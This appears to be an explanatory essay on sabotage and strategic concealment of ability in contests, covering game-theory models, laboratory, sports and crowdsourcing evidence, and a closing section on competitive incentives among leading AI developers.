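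Carl sabotages Ana if he knows she is able. If he is unsure, he works instead as long as he thinks the chance that she is able is below about 28%. Able employees never sabotage in this model, because working helps them at least as much as sabotage and takes less effort.

Now suppose one employee in five is able, Ana is one of them, and the early prize is 53. If she works in the first period, she produces 6 units and reveals her ability. If she rests, she produces 3, the same as a weak employee who works, so Carl learns nothing about her ability.

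If Ana works in the first period, her chance of winning the early prize rises by 29 percentage points, which is worth 15.4, or 5.4 net of her effort. But a weak rival who knew she was able would sabotage her in the second period, cutting her chance of beating him from 79% to 70%. Since four in five rivals are weak, revealing her ability would lower her payoff by 5.8 on average. This is more than the 5.4 she would gain, so she rests. If sabotage were impossible, the same prizes would make everyone work in both periods.

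In Gürtler and Münster's two-round game, contestants know each other's abilities and hold back early because a lead would make them targets for sabotage. Ana's early output gives her no lead in the second period, so she holds back only to keep Carl from learning how able she is.

Ishida likens this to the ratchet effect. A factory worker works slowly to look less capable, because easily beating this year's quota may lead to a higher one next year. A manager could solve that problem by promising not to raise the quota. Ana's employer can't solve her problem with a similar promise, because the threat comes from Carl.

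### Why two contestants are enough

In Münster's model, the strongest contestant becomes the preferred target only when rivals have a choice of victims. Carl's only rival is Ana, but he chooses between sabotaging her and working, and her ability affects which is better. Sabotage cancels her work, which is worth 3 units if she is able and 2 if she is weak. His own work adds 2 units in either case.

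The result would not hold if sabotage destroyed 2 units no matter who the victim was. Attacking an able Ana would then leave Carl 3 units behind, no better than if he had worked, and would take more effort. He would never attack, so she would have no reason to hide her ability. Ishida's argument therefore applies better to sabotage that wastes a rival's time or disables their tools than to sabotage that spoils a fixed amount of finished work.

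### Rewarding early or late results

Ishida proves that no pair of prizes can make everyone work in both periods, provided sabotage costs only moderately more than work (less than 14.5 in the example). If everyone works in the first period, their outputs reveal their abilities, and some weak employees learn that they face an able rival. No late prize makes work the best choice for such an employee, because he prefers work to rest only if the prize is at least 62.5, but prefers sabotage to work once it is above about 22.

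The employer can still prevent sabotage, at the price of some lost effort, by changing how much weight each period carries.

| Scheme | Early prize | Late prize | Who works early | Who works late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast track | 53 | 45 | Everyone | Only the able |
| Late selection | 53 | 80 | Only the weak | Everyone |

Under the fast track, able contestants can safely show their ability because the late prize is too small to be worth sabotaging anyone for, but it is also too small to make weak contestants work. Under late selection, able contestants hide their ability in the first period, and everyone competes in earnest in the second.

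Late selection requires able employees to be rare. If the late prize were 80 and more than about 28% of employees were able, the weak would sabotage even rivals they knew nothing about, so looking ordinary would not protect anyone. A smaller late prize raises this limit, but never above about 41%.

Ishida suggests that the fast track suits industries such as software and fashion, where the best idea matters most, and that late selection suits car-making, where every task must be done well. This might explain why American firms pick out stars early while Japanese firms often wait 10 to 15 years. Ishida also cites a Japanese saying that a tall tree catches much wind. But the paper doesn't test the explanation, and there are others, such as Prendergast's argument that Japanese firms can delay promotion because their workers have few chances to move elsewhere.

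### Hiding results without reducing effort

Ana has to hold back because Carl sees what she produces. If he couldn't see it until the contest ended, she could work in the first period, gain 5.4 and lose nothing later. Prizes of 53 and 80 would then make everyone work in both periods, which is impossible when outputs are visible. Her ability stays hidden from Carl either way, but the company loses 3 units of output if she hides it by resting.

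In *Information Policy in Tournaments with Sabotage*, Gürtler, Münster and Nieken (2013) make the same case for contests in which the current leader attracts the most sabotage. If the employer withholds interim results, taking an early lead no longer attracts extra sabotage. They also tested the idea in a laboratory experiment.

Partial secrecy may not prevent sabotage. Suppose Ana's employer keeps outputs secret but announces who won the first period. A weak loser will then think the winner is more likely to be able. In the example, the estimate rises from 20% to 28.3%, just above the 27.8% at which sabotage becomes worthwhile. Able employees would still work in the first period, but weak losers would sabotage those who won.

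An employer may also find it hard to withhold feedback. *Feedback in Tournaments under Commitment Problems* finds that an employer that can't commit to a feedback policy at the start ends up revealing interim performance. If employees expect to hear any news that would motivate them, they can draw conclusions from hearing nothing.

An employer that can commit to a disclosure policy in advance can reveal contestants' abilities in some cases and hide them in others. *Harnessing beliefs to optimally disclose contestants' types* (Serena, 2021) studies a two-person contest without sabotage that works much like a raffle. The employer gets the most effort by promising to reveal abilities only when both contestants are able. Two able people work hardest when they know they are evenly matched, and secrecy in other cases keeps weak contestants from learning that they face someone better.

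This policy would also be safe in Ishida's model. Able employees never sabotage, so they can learn about each other without harm. A weak employee hears nothing regardless of the rival's ability, and so never gets the information that would make sabotage worthwhile.

### When it pays to show strength

Rivals who learn that they face someone much stronger may give up, in which case hiding strength is a mistake. *Showing Off or Laying Low* (Denter, Morgan and Sisak, 2018) analyses a contest between an incumbent, whose ability everyone knows, and a newcomer, whose ability is private. Before the contest, the newcomer can spend resources on a display of ability, such as a dazzling presentation. The contest itself works like a raffle and does not allow sabotage, so the incumbent can respond only by working more or less.

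As in the earlier raffle example, the incumbent works hardest against an equal. Suppose the prize is worth 100, and a unit of effort costs an able newcomer 1 but costs a weak newcomer or the incumbent 2. The incumbent puts in 11.1 units against an able newcomer and 12.5 against a weak one. An able newcomer can expect a payoff of 44.4 if the incumbent knows the newcomer is able, but only 41.8 if the incumbent thinks the newcomer is weak.

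A weak newcomer would gain 2.9 by passing for able, so the display must lower their payoff by at least that much to deter them from copying it. Any action lowers an able newcomer's payoff by half as much, so the same display takes away about 1.5 and the able newcomer still gains overall.

The answer reverses against a stronger incumbent. If the incumbent's unit cost of effort is 1.2, an able newcomer is only slightly better, and the incumbent works harder after learning this. The newcomer's payoff is 29.8 if the incumbent knows its ability and 31.1 if the incumbent expects a weak opponent, so the newcomer should hide its strength. Denter and colleagues call this the "Law of Exceptionalism". When newcomers are of two types, with unit costs c_L and c_H, the able type reveals its strength only if the incumbent's unit cost is at least √(c_L × c_H), which is about 1.41 here.

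They give the example of a mystery swimmer entering a race against the best high-school swimmers. If the swimmer is Mark Spitz, an Olympic champion long past his prime, he should keep his name secret, because the others would train harder for a chance to beat him. If the swimmer is Michael Phelps, he should leak his name, because the others would see no point in trying.

Denter and colleagues find that when an exceptional newcomer reveals their ability, the incumbent also gains, because the incumbent avoids wasting effort on a contest they will probably lose. The newcomer and the incumbent therefore agree about when the newcomer should reveal their ability. In Ishida's model the two contestants would disagree, because learning about Ana helps Carl attack her.

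A contestant who visibly holds back may be trying to show strength. *Signaling strength with handicaps* (2022) describes states that reduce their own combat effectiveness to prove that they are strong. This works if strong states fight better under a handicap than weak ones do.

### Whether rivals give up or fight back

Whether contestants display or conceal their strength depends on what rivals do when they learn of it. Ishida's model can produce either response. Suppose the late prize is 55 and Carl, who is weak, is about to compete with Ana for it.

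| What Carl knows | Cost of sabotage | What he does | Ana's chance of beating him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that one employee in five is able | 12 or 20 | Works | 79% |
| Ana is able | 12 | Sabotages her | 70% |
| Ana is able | 20 | Gives up | 95% |

Ana should hide her ability if sabotage costs 12 and show it if sabotage costs 20. The change comes at 13.75, where Carl is indifferent between attacking and giving up. Her ability and the prize stay the same, so we can't tell whether a strong contestant will hide without knowing what rivals can do in response.

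Rivals can also respond by competing harder. *Information sharing in contests* (Kovenock, Morath and Münster, 2010) studies two firms in a contest that the higher spender always wins, such as some research races. Each firm knows what winning is worth to itself but not to its rival. If the two values are independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, a firm's expected profit depends on secrecy as follows.

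| Value of winning | Profit if neither firm reveals its value | Profit if only this firm does |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12.5 | 6.8 |
| 100 | 50 | 36.8 |

When the firm with a value of 100 reveals it, rivals with values below 36.8 give up. The others spend so much that the firm gains nothing, on average, from competing with them, so it profits only from the rivals who quit. In this example, the strongest firm loses the most by revealing its value.

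Kovenock and colleagues prove that, when firms decide independently, each has a higher expected profit if it keeps its information private, whether or not the other shares. The same holds if the firms differ in their costs instead. An agreement to share would leave their expected profits unchanged, because each would gain as much from learning the other's information as it lost by revealing its own. The agreement would also reduce their total effort.

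These results differ from Denter and colleagues' partly because luck plays a different role in the contests studied. Serena notes that contestants may want to disclose their strength in raffle-like contests, but not in contests that the highest spender always wins. In a raffle, the weaker side always has some chance of winning, so it adjusts its effort gradually. When the highest spender always wins, a rival who knows the firm's strength has more to gain from outspending it.

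### Feigning weakness before a war

A contestant may want rivals to back down, but also want them unprepared if they fight. *Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev, 2009) analyses this dilemma in disputes between states. One state, which knows whether it is strong or weak, demands a share of a disputed territory. The other either accepts or goes to war, and can pay extra to arm before fighting. The first state wants to look strong during the bargaining and weak once the fighting starts.

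Suppose the territory is worth 100, war costs each side 5 and arming costs another 20. The first state's chances of winning a war are as follows.

| First state | Against an unprepared opponent | Against an armed opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 80% | 50% |
| Weak | 40% | 30% |

Arming is worth 30 to the opponent if the first state is strong and 10 if it is weak. The opponent therefore arms if it thinks the first state is more than 50% likely to be strong. Suppose it initially puts that probability at 60%.

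In the equilibrium that Slantchev describes, a weak state demands 65, and the opponent accepts. A strong state sometimes demands 75. This is a credible sign of strength because the opponent responds by arming and fighting a third of the time, a risk a weak state wouldn't take. The strong state gets 75 if the opponent gives way and can expect 45 from a war, so demanding 75 yields 65 on average. Since demanding 65 yields the same, the strong state can mix the two, and in equilibrium it feigns weakness by demanding 65 two thirds of the time.

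The feint avoids a war in this example, but in other cases a strong state may want one. If it would rather fight even an armed opponent than accept the terms a weak state could get, it makes the modest demand hoping that the opponent will reject it and fight unprepared.

Slantchev finds that feints become less common as surprise becomes more valuable. If a strong state could beat an unprepared opponent 90% of the time instead of 80%, the opponent would have more to fear from failing to arm. It would arm once it saw a 33% chance, rather than a 50% chance, that the state was strong, and the strong state would feign weakness only a third of the time.

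Slantchev's main case is China's entry into the Korean War. In late November 1950, American commanders estimated that at most about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers" faced more than 440,000 United Nations troops. China had in fact moved over 300,000 soldiers into North Korea, with orders to stand motionless whenever aircraft appeared. The American government had seen few signs of preparation and concluded that China was unlikely to intervene. China's surprise attack defeated the United Nations offensive, but by hiding its troops, China had given up its best chance of deterring that offensive.

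The episode fits the model but does not prove that Chinese leaders reasoned this way. Slantchev acknowledges that some scholars think China's threats were credible and Washington mistakenly dismissed them, while others think China wanted to fight.

### What silence reveals

If rivals know that the strong hide their ability, they shouldn't take modest behaviour as proof of weakness. In the bargaining example, a modest demand lowers the opponent's estimate that the state is strong only from 60% to 50%. Feigning weakness catches the opponent unprepared only if strong states sometimes show their strength. If they always feigned weakness, the demand would reveal nothing, the estimate would stay at 60%, and the opponent would arm against every state that made a modest demand.

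In Ishida's late-selection scheme, by contrast, all the able employees can hide at once. Carl knows that they do, so Ana's low output leaves his estimate at 20%, which is too low to make an attack worthwhile. When everyone hides, rivals keep their initial beliefs, so hiding protects the strong only if rivals already believed that strength was rare.

Carl can infer more from an employee's silence if weak employees have a reason to reveal their weakness. Suppose half of the weak employees prove that they are weak, perhaps because they are asking for extra training. Of every 100 employees, 20 able and 40 weak ones then remain silent. The chance that a silent employee is able rises from 20% to 33%, which is enough to make Carl attack.

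Whether firms stay silent can depend on how rivals interpret silence. Kovenock and colleagues also consider firms that already know their own values when they decide whether to provide proof of them. In one equilibrium no firm provides proof, and in another every firm does, because a rival would take a firm's silence to mean that the two were equally strong and would compete fiercely. The equilibrium with disclosure is fragile because each firm would do just as well by staying silent.

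Slantchev argues that open political debate makes it hard for democratic leaders to conceal whether they are willing to fight. A strong democracy then has to run a greater risk of war to get the same terms, and a weak one gets worse terms. In the example, a weak state gets 65 of the territory's 100 when strong states sometimes imitate it, but could get only 45 if the opponent knew it was weak.

Weakness is also harder to prove than strength. In Denter and colleagues' model, a newcomer facing a strong incumbent would like to look weak, but an able newcomer could more easily make any sacrifice meant to prove weakness. Merely claiming to be weak is even less convincing. If Ana told Carl that she found the work difficult, he would have no reason to believe her, since an able employee would also gain from saying this. An understatement can keep rivals from becoming more suspicious, but it won't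 reassure rivals who expect the strong to understate their ability and can't check the claim.

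## What experiments, sport and online contests show

Researchers have gathered far more evidence on whether rivals attack the strongest contestant than on whether strong contestants respond by working less or hiding their ability. People who sabotage colleagues usually hide it, so economists have mostly studied laboratory games, where they can record every choice; sport, where referees note foul play; and an online competition whose organiser kept every vote.

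### Choosing a victim in the laboratory

Harbring and colleagues tested their model, in which sabotage raises the victim's cost of effort, on 180 students who played in groups of three for 30 rounds. Sabotaging a rival cost 5 talers, the laboratory's currency. The winner of each round received 1,500 talers and the other two players 500 each. Before any sabotage, a unit of effort cost an underdog 40% more than it cost a favourite. The word "sabotage" did not appear in the instructions, and players instead gave each rival an "A" or a "B".

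In half of the groups, players did not learn who had attacked whom, although a player attacked by both rivals could work it out. In the other half, the computer named the saboteurs. The table shows how often players attacked when they had the opportunity.

| Group | Attack | Saboteurs unnamed | Saboteurs named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three favourites | Favourite on favourite | 48.0% | 54.4% |
| Two favourites, one underdog | Favourite on favourite | 61.2% | 41.8% |
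| | Favourite on underdog | 54.5% | 36.3% |
| | Underdog on favourite | 49.5% | 43.2% |
| One favourite, two underdogs | Underdog on favourite | 73.7% | 55.7% |
| | Underdog on underdog | 66.8% | 41.8% |
| | Favourite on underdog | 49.8% | 60.7% |

When saboteurs were anonymous, a lone favourite suffered most. Rivals took 74% of their opportunities to attack the favourite and 58% of those to attack an underdog. This difference almost disappeared when the group had two favourites. The favourites attacked each other slightly more often than they attacked the underdog, but the underdog attacked them less, so all three players suffered about the same amount of sabotage.

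Underdogs attacked a favourite 74% of the time when the group had one favourite and 50% when it had two. Harbring and colleagues call this resignation, meaning that an underdog who faces two stronger players sees little hope of winning and doesn't bother to attack. Money does not explain so large a drop. If nobody else sabotages and everyone then works as the theory predicts, attacking a favourite brings an underdog about 21 talers when the third player is another underdog and about 18 when it is another favourite, both well above the 5 talers that an attack costs.

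Money also doesn't explain why the underdogs preferred to attack the favourite. In this game, an attack raises the victim's cost of effort by a percentage, so it adds more to an underdog's cost, which is already higher. The attacker's chance of winning depends only on the rivals' combined costs, so an underdog gains about 29 talers by attacking the other underdog, compared with 21 for attacking the favourite. The players seem to have followed a rule of thumb, to stop the most likely winner, even though attacking the other underdog would have earned them more. The experiment is therefore good evidence of what people are inclined to do, but it doesn't confirm the calculation in Münster's model, where each attack destroys the same amount whoever the victim is.

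The players also sabotaged much less than the theory predicts. In every type of anonymous group, everyone attacked both rivals in at most 12% of rounds.

The lone favourite still won most often, in 43% of rounds against 28% for each underdog. In theory, the favourite would have had a 47% chance of winning if everyone had sabotaged everyone else or nobody had sabotaged anyone. With only 300 rounds, the gap of four percentage points could easily be luck. Sabotage in this experiment was aimed mainly at the lone favourite, but it did not come close to equalising the players' chances.

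### What changes when victims know the saboteur

Naming the saboteurs reduced the underdogs' attacks on the lone favourite from 74% to 56% of opportunities, and the favourite then suffered only slightly more sabotage than each underdog did. But the underdogs' attacks on each other fell even further, so they singled out the favourite more clearly than when they were anonymous. The favourite attacked more often when saboteurs were named, though that change could be due to chance.

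Revenge explains part of this pattern. When players knew who had attacked them, they were more likely to attack that person in the next round. Players who did not know often hit back at both rivals. In groups with two favourites, a favourite who had been attacked once retaliated against both rivals, including the one who had done nothing, 46% of the time when saboteurs were anonymous and 21% of the time when they were named.

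Fear of revenge may deter rivals from attacking a strong contestant, but a strong contestant who does retaliate gives them a further reason to attack. In a group that stays together for 30 rounds, frequent attacks on one player may therefore reflect a quarrel from earlier rounds as well as that player's strength. Naming saboteurs does not reliably deter them either, since in groups of three equal players sabotage was no lower when saboteurs were named.

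### Votes in a design competition

A much larger body of evidence comes from Threadless, an online T-shirt company that holds weekly design contests. Members of the site have seven days after a design is submitted to give it between zero and five stars. The company then prints several of the highest-rated designs and pays their designers. Designers can rate their rivals' work, but nobody outside the company sees who gave which rating, so designers can't retaliate against the particular people who rated them low.

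Riedl, Grad and Lettl (2024), in *Competition and Collaboration in Crowdsourcing Communities*, analysed 38 million ratings that about 75,000 designers gave to 154,000 designs over ten years. They looked for sabotage in zero-star ratings, though some designs deserve no stars. They compared each designer's ratings in weeks when that designer was competing with their ratings in other weeks. At the same time, they compared the ratings each design received from competitors with those from designers who were not competing that week. This let them distinguish sabotage from harsh judging, which would appear every week, and from bad designs, which would get zeros from both groups.

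When competing, designers were on average 0.8 percentage points less likely to give a rival's design zero stars. But this average combines two opposite tendencies. Riedl and colleagues measured skill by the average rating of a designer's earlier work, which was typically about 2.3 stars. Their estimates imply that competing changes a rater's chance of giving zero stars by the following amounts, in percentage points.

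| Rater's skill | Rating a designer with skill 1.5 | Rating a designer with skill 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | −2.5 | +0.4 |
| 3 | −0.7 | +2.2 |

Competing made strong designers harsher towards other strong designers and more lenient towards weak ones. At the very top, the increase reached six points, but that figure is based on few ratings because hardly any designers averaged 3.5 stars or more. Past winners were more likely both to sabotage and to be sabotaged, mostly by one another.

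Designers' response to a larger prize supports the view that these zeros were strategic. In 2005, Threadless doubled the prize from $500 to $1,000 without advance notice, so designers could not plan around the change. Designers were 3.7 percentage points less likely to give a zero when they were competing in the six months before the increase, but only 1.5 points less likely in the six months after. The bigger prize made competitors less generous, as Lazear's model predicts, although on average they were still more generous than designers with nothing at stake.

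This is the best evidence that contestants who can choose their victims freely target strong rivals. Designers had many rivals to choose from, since a typical contest had about 400 entries, and the pattern also appeared outside existing feuds between pairs of designers. However, the rating scale makes strong designers better targets, because a zero takes three stars from a design that deserves three but only one from a design that deserves one. The ratings therefore can't show whether designers marked down strong rivals because those rivals were more likely to win or because each attack did more damage.

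The amount of sabotage is also puzzling because it should hardly be worthwhile when 400 rivals share the benefit of each attack. Yet *Strategic Behavior in Contests with Ability Heterogeneous Agents* (Riedl, Grad and Lettl, 2019), an earlier version of the study, found more sabotage in larger contests. One reason may be that an attack at Threadless takes a single click. In the paper's model, each further attack on a strong rival is also worth more than the last, so a designer does best to mark down all the strong rivals or none of them. Sabotage in an office takes time and planning for each victim, and the limits this creates may not apply where one person can attack dozens of rivals in a few minutes.

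Riedl and colleagues estimate that without sabotage, a different design would have had the highest rating in 12% of all contests and 25% of close ones. In most contests the same design would have come first either way, partly because so many of the votes came from people who were not competing.

### Fouls, penalties and interference

Sport provides thousands of recorded attacks. In most sports, though, each side has only one opponent, so a match can show who sabotages but not which rival a contestant would choose to attack.

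*Sabotage in Tournaments with Heterogeneous Contestants* (Deutscher, Frick and colleagues, 2013) examined sabotage in German football. The data came from 765 top-division matches between 2005 and 2008, according to a conference summary (Prinz, Gürtler and colleagues, *Sabotage in Tournaments with Heterogenous Contestants*). The researchers used betting odds to identify the favourite, successful tackles to measure productive effort and fouls to measure sabotage. Favourites made more of the successful tackles and underdogs committed more of the fouls. Matches between unequal teams were also less intense.

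Riedl and colleagues report that Balafoutas, Lindner and Sutter (2012) also found that weaker judo fighters were more likely to break the rules to hinder an opponent. At Threadless, by contrast, strong designers did most of the sabotage. This may be because designers can't improve their submissions once voting opens, so sabotage doesn't take effort away from their own work, whereas a good football team can spend that effort on scoring.

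A foul is also an uncertain sign of sabotage. Players foul because they are late, tired or angry, and a team with less of the ball has more chances to foul. *Dirty Air, Dirty Play* (Grund and Hirsch, 2026) compares how often the same German players fouled on days with clean and dirty air between 2009 and 2024. When the concentration of fine particles rose by 10 micrograms per cubic metre, fouls rose by just under 1%, and most of the increase came from players in weaker teams. Grund and Hirsch suggest that dirty air impairs weaker players more and so gives them a stronger motive to sabotage. But the extra fouls may simply be tackles that tired players mistimed.

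Frustration is another possible cause. *Sabotage in dynamic tournaments with heterogeneous contestants* (2023), a study of European football, confirms that weaker teams foul more. But when teams were losing badly, favourites became more unsporting than underdogs. A foul can do little to rescue a lost match, so this looks more like anger at an unexpected defeat than an attempt to win. The study also found that referees showed the most yellow cards when only one goal separated the teams. This fits strategy better, because a foul is most likely to affect the result when the score is that close.

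Horse racing is closer to a contest in which competitors can choose whom to sabotage, because many horses run at once. *The Hidden Perils of Affirmative Action* (Brown and Chowdhury, 2016) examined 19,635 British races from 2011 and 2012. About 60% were handicaps, in which the better horses carry extra weight to even out the chances. Racing officials recorded 1,099 cases of interference, such as one horse forcing another off its line. Interference was substantially more common in handicaps, and most common when the betting odds were close. It also helped the offenders, who finished an average of 1.43 places higher than the odds had suggested.

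Brown and Chowdhury's results show when jockeys interfere, but not whether they aim at the strongest horse. The odds reflect each horse's chances after the extra weight, so Brown and Chowdhury could not tell which horses were strongest before the weight was added. A jockey can also interfere only with a horse that is close by. During a race in France in 1979, the champion jockey Lester Piggott stole the whip of another rider who, he later remarked, had had no chance of winning.

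The races suggest that a favourite far ahead of the field may be safer than one only slightly better. The football evidence is mixed. Grund and Hirsch cite Deutscher and Schneemann (2017), among others, as evidence that sabotage rises as the performance gap grows, especially among underdogs. Both findings could be true if contestants stop attacking when they are too far behind to catch up, but neither the races nor the football studies show where that point lies.

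### Norms, spite and hidden acts

Many people refrain from sabotage even when they would gain from it, and their reasons appear to be partly moral. *Sabotage in Tournaments* (Harbring and Irlenbusch, 2011) reports a laboratory contest with an employer and several workers. Workers sabotaged one another more when the gap between the prizes was larger, and less when the instructions used the word "sabotage" instead of a neutral term. The word did not change the payoffs, so it must have reduced sabotage by reminding people what they were doing.

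The rate of 74% against a lone favourite probably overstates how often people would attack in an office, because a student who gives a rival a "B" can overlook the harm more easily than an employee who deletes a colleague's files. The comparison between targets is more reliable than the overall rate, because the neutral wording applied to both. Norms could still affect the choice of target, since people may think it fairer to pull down someone who is ahead than someone who is struggling. That would explain why the underdogs in Harbring and colleagues' experiment attacked the favourite when the other underdog was the more profitable victim. Leniency towards weak designers at Threadless also fits this explanation.

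Some people also seem to enjoy doing harm. Stäbler (2024), in *Disclosure Policy in Contests with Sabotage and Group Size Uncertainty*, gave 195 people money to spend on their own performance or on sabotage that hit all their rivals equally. The winner received €18. More spiteful people, as measured by their willingness to destroy someone else's points in a separate task, sabotaged more in the contest. Sabotage fell as the number of contestants rose from two to five, but by less than the theory predicts, and in groups of three or more, people sabotaged more than self-interest would justify. Because nobody could single out a victim, the experiment does not show whether spiteful people prefer to sabotage strong or weak rivals.

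Each method also misses some kinds of sabotage. Referees and racing officials record only the fouls they see and decide to punish, so their records miss fouls that players hide well. Threadless recorded every vote, but Riedl and colleagues could infer sabotage only from differences between averages and could not tell whether any particular score of zero was dishonest. Laboratory records are complete, but participants can use only the form of attack that the researcher designed. None of these settings captures quiet refusals to help or share information, which are probably the most common form of sabotage at work. If people take more care to hide attacks on prominent colleagues, office records would understate how much sabotage strong contestants face.

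### Whether strong contestants work less

Holding back is harder to detect than an attack because people have many other reasons for doing little. According to Riedl and colleagues, laboratory studies by Charness and colleagues (2014) and by Harbring and Irlenbusch found that people work less when sabotage is possible. The theory predicts this fall in average effort, but the average does not show who cut back or whether they did so to avoid becoming targets.

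Gürtler and colleagues came closer to isolating the fear of becoming a target. Their experiment compared contests in which players saw the interim results with contests in which they did not. Players put in more productive effort when these results were hidden, as the theory predicts.

However, hiding the ranking could also raise effort by preventing the discouragement effect, since players can't tell that a contest has become lopsided. The result supports the sabotage explanation only if hiding the ranking raises effort more when players can attack than when they can't. It also applies to whoever is ahead, regardless of ability.

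In the experiment by Harbring and colleagues, favourites did not appear to hold back. Their average effort was about 123 units in groups with two or three favourites and 127 in groups with only one, even though lone favourites suffered far more sabotage. The theory predicted less than 90 in each case. But these players had little to gain by holding back, because their rivals already knew who the favourites were, and all the sabotage in each round took place before anyone chose how hard to work.

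One comparison suggests that sabotage can discourage people by more than the added cost alone would. Harbring and colleagues looked at rounds in which two players faced a unit cost of 2.4 and the third a cost of 2.8. In groups of three favourites, the two players with lower costs worked harder, as expected. In groups of two favourites and an underdog, the same costs arose when each favourite had been attacked once and the underdog had not been attacked. The favourites then worked less than players with the same costs in the equal groups, and slightly less than the underdog. The attacks alone can't explain this, since the players in the equal groups had been attacked too. The favourites may have resented that the underdog had escaped. However, they were reacting to attacks that had already happened, which differs from holding back to prevent one.

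Outside the laboratory, strong contestants do not seem to stay away. Riedl and colleagues estimated how much sabotage each design at Threadless had suffered and checked whether its designer entered again the next week. They report how re-entry changed when sabotage rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much the amount normally varied.

| Designer's skill | Change in likelihood of entering the next contest |
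|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | −16% |
| Second-lowest fifth | −8% |
| Second-highest fifth | +8% |
| Highest fifth | +12% |

This is the opposite of Münster's prediction that the ablest may stay out. Riedl and colleagues suggest that strong designers find fierce competition engaging. But designers saw only their average score, so they could not tell sabotage from honest low ratings. A simpler possibility is that strong designers with disappointing scores wanted to try again. People who don't know that their success attracts sabotage have no reason to avoid success. The result therefore weakens the claim that sabotage drives able people out, but only for contests where the victims can't see the sabotage.

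Evidence from football does little to answer this question. Garicano and Palacios-Huerta, in another paper called *Sabotage in Tournaments*, found that when leagues increased the reward for winning a match, teams attacked more but also sabotaged more, so the number of goals did not change. Teams that were ahead became more conservative, but they did so to protect their lead, not to become a less attractive target.

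Mueller-Langer and Andreoli-Versbach (2017), in *Leading-Effect, Risk-Taking and Sabotage in Two-Stage Tournaments*, studied professional teams that met in two stages. They tested whether a team with an early lead worked harder because the prize was closer, whether it sabotaged its opponent to protect the lead, and whether the team behind took more risks. They found none of these effects. This is evidence against the idea that leaders generally turn to sabotage, but it reveals little about whether they hold back, because in Gürtler and Münster's model contestants avoid an early lead only when at least two rivals can attack them, and these teams had one opponent each.

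### Whether strong contestants hide

There is even less evidence on concealment, and most of it concerns what organisers hide rather than what contestants hide. Stäbler mainly tested whether it matters if contestants know how many rivals they have. Each person belonged to a group of three or five and had either a 25% or a 75% chance of entering each contest. In some rounds they could choose different amounts of effort and sabotage for each possible number of contestants, while in others they had to choose one amount of each without knowing the number.

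Keeping contestants from knowing whether they had rivals left average effort and sabotage almost unchanged. But it raised the group's total output by about 30% in the three versions of the experiment where a contestant had at least a 6% chance of being alone. People who knew they were alone did little work, because they were sure to win. Those who did not know worked as if they had rivals, and nobody was there to sabotage their output. In the fourth version, where the chance of being alone was 0.4%, secrecy made no difference.

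An organiser can therefore reduce the harm from sabotage without reducing the amount of sabotage. But all the contestants in this experiment were equally able, so it could not test whether strong contestants gain by hiding their strength.

The television quiz *The Weakest Link* is closer to that problem. Contestants answer questions to build up a shared pot of money and vote out one player after each round until two remain, who compete for the whole pot. Levitt (2004) pointed out in *Testing Theories of Discrimination* that contestants have an incentive to vote out the weakest player early on, because that player adds least to the pot, but the strongest near the end, because that player is most likely to beat them in the final.

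A strong player therefore has reason to perform well at first and then to look mediocre before the last votes, although every deliberate mistake makes the pot smaller. Unlike in most contests, everyone on the show hears every answer, and voters can eliminate a player completely without any effort. Levitt used the votes to study discrimination by race, sex and age, not to find out whether players hid their ability. Votes can show whether contestants turn against the strongest player, but concealment is much harder to detect because a deliberate wrong answer sounds the same as a real mistake.

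## Whether leading AI developers have reason to understate their progress

An AI company can hide its strength more easily than a quiz contestant can, because it decides which models outsiders can use and which results to publish. The leading developers include Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT), and Google DeepMind (Gemini). Whether any of them would gain by looking weaker depends on how closely their competition resembles the contests in which leaders attract attacks.

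### How closely the competition fits the models

In Gürtler and Münster's model, leading is a disadvantage when there is one prize, there are at least three contestants, the ranking is visible, and the leader cannot get out of rivals' reach. The AI industry has enough contestants but only partly meets the other conditions.

AI developers are not currently competing for a single prize, because companies that fall behind still earn money and can recover within months. Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026) reported that in July 2026 none of Google's models was among the ten most used on OpenRouter, a service through which software developers reach many companies' models. By late November, 商傳媒's *Google 7週連發4款模型 主管揭密靠AI自我迭代突破* (2026) reported, OpenRouter customers were spending more on Google's models than on OpenAI's. When each rank has its own prize, rivals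 may gain more by attacking whoever ranks next to them than by attacking the leader.

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to design and train their successors, could change this. If the first company to do it well could improve its models faster than anyone could follow, coming second might be worth very little. Experts disagree about how close this is. Some observers see AI's growing role in AI research as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see a mundane extension of existing software tools, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop hosted by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. What company leaders believe matters more for predicting their companies' behaviour than which view is right.

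Rankings of released models are public but imprecise. The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an error range of about 151.5 to 158.4. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes the leading models as nearly indistinguishable. A rival can therefore tell which companies are near the top but can't be sure which is first.

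Developers that reach first place have not always kept it, either. According to the forecasting firm FutureSearch, Gemini 3 Pro and its successor both ranked first on another public index at launch, the successor by four points. Google's best models were later about 15 points behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

A company can single out one competitor by suing it or hiring away its researchers, but a cheaper or better product takes customers from all its competitors.

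### Copying and sabotage

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Weight theft means stealing the numbers that make up a trained model. Neither is sabotage, because both help the copier without making the leader's models worse.

Whether a rival copies or sabotages affects everyone in the contest. Suppose three companies compete for one prize, luck follows the Gumbel distribution used earlier, and the leader's output is 2 while each rival's is 1. The first rival can either copy, which raises its own output by 0.5, or sabotage, which lowers the leader's output by 0.5.

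| | Leader's chance | First rival's chance | Second rival's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 57.6% | 21.2% | 21.2% |
| First rival copies | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |
| First rival sabotages | 45.2% | 27.4% | 27.4% |

Copying the leader is better for a rival than sabotaging it, because the copier keeps the whole benefit, whereas sabotage helps any other rival just as much. Münster found that contestants sabotage less in large contests because most of the benefit goes to others. Contest size does not discourage copying in the same way. Copiers also choose their targets differently. They prefer the strongest model because they can learn the most from it, and they would prefer it even if its maker had no chance of winning.

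Other acts come closer to the models.

| Act | Leader's output or costs | Attacker's own output | Is it sabotage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Unchanged | Rises | No |
| Weight theft | Unchanged | Rises | No |
| Hiring the leader's researchers | Output falls | Usually rises | Partly |
| Disabling the leader's data centre | Output falls | Unchanged | Yes, if a rival does it to win |
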